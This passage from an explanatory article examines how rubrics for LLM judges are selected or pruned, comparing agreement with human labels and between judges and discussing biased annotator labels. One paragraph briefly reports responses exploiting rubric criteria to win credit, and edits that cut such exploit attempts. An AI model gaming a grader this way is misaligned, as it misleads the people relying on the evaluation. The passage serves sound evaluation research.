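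Krippendorff's alpha between the judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499 at the same time, so the judges agreed less with each other under the rubric that matched people better. The study's other rubrics also show no clear link between the two measures. The rubric with the lowest alpha (0.319) predicted people's choices best (68.7%), and the rubric with the highest alpha (0.582) did almost as well (68.2%).

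The improvement of 3.6 percentage points mostly brought a weak rubric up to the level of its competitors, which scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, the improved rubric did worse than no rubric. Selection also reduced coverage. In one dataset, the share of criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%.

Roy and colleagues had a model revise the criteria to make them harder to exploit, for instance by stating when a response should not get credit. This reduced successful attempts to exploit them from 46.4% to 36.0%, but accuracy in predicting people's preferences stayed at about 65%. So an edit can make a rubric harder to exploit without bringing ordinary verdicts any closer to people's. Han and Kim found much the same, although their edits had a different purpose.

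### Dropping clauses that judges can't apply consistently

A team without human labels could remove contested clauses instead of guessing what they mean. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *CalibratedRubric*. If all the judges agree on a clause for a of the n outputs they assess, its score is

(a + 1) / (n + 2)

and the strictest version of the method keeps clauses that score at least 0.80. The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards 0.5 when there are few outputs, so a clause can't pass because of one or two lucky agreements. It needs at least three judges to be informative.

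On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, kappa between the LLM judges' majority verdicts and those labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743. This is the largest improvement in agreement with people among the methods described here, but the two figures were calculated on different sets of clauses. Suppose a panel agrees with people on 95% of its verdicts on easy clauses and 65% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Dropping the hard clauses raises its agreement from 80% to 95% without changing any verdict, and the rubric then covers less of what people cared about.

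The method can discard many clauses. It kept 286 of 624 in one set of financial tasks and 81 of 195 in another. Agreement rose to about 0.97 in both, but the reference labels came from an LLM, so this doesn't show closer agreement with people. On the legal tasks, the score poorly predicted which clauses the judges would apply as people did, with a correlation of 0.127. The judges also remained more lenient than people, marking clauses as met 56–63% of the time, compared with 47% for people. A clause on which all the judges are too lenient gets a high score, so the method keeps it.

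Dropping a clause is reasonable if it duplicates another or depends on something judges can't see in the output. If the clause covers something important, sending the verdicts on it to people or reporting them separately is better. Dropping the clause about naming the people responsible would remove the disagreement, but also the information the managers needed.

### When the human labels are biased

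Human labels help only if they represent what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Suppose auditors label the audit summaries and tend to prefer complete reports, while the managers need short ones. A method that selects criteria by how well they predict the labels will favour completeness. The judges will then agree more with each other and with the labels, but their verdicts will be less useful to the managers.

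Roy and colleagues' selection rule doesn't protect against this. It drops length as a criterion when longer responses win about half the time, but it would keep length if the annotators consistently preferred longer responses, whether or not that preference served users. Testing on other pairs from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, since the same kind of annotators labelled those pairs. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety requirements.

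More labels from the same group reduce random mistakes but do not remove a preference the group shares. Better instructions for the annotators might help, but if the same team writes those instructions and revises the rubric, its assumptions can shape both. Finding the bias requires a source of verdicts that does not share it. For the audit summaries, a researcher could ask the managers to judge a sample, or test whether managers make better decisions after reading the summaries the judges passed.
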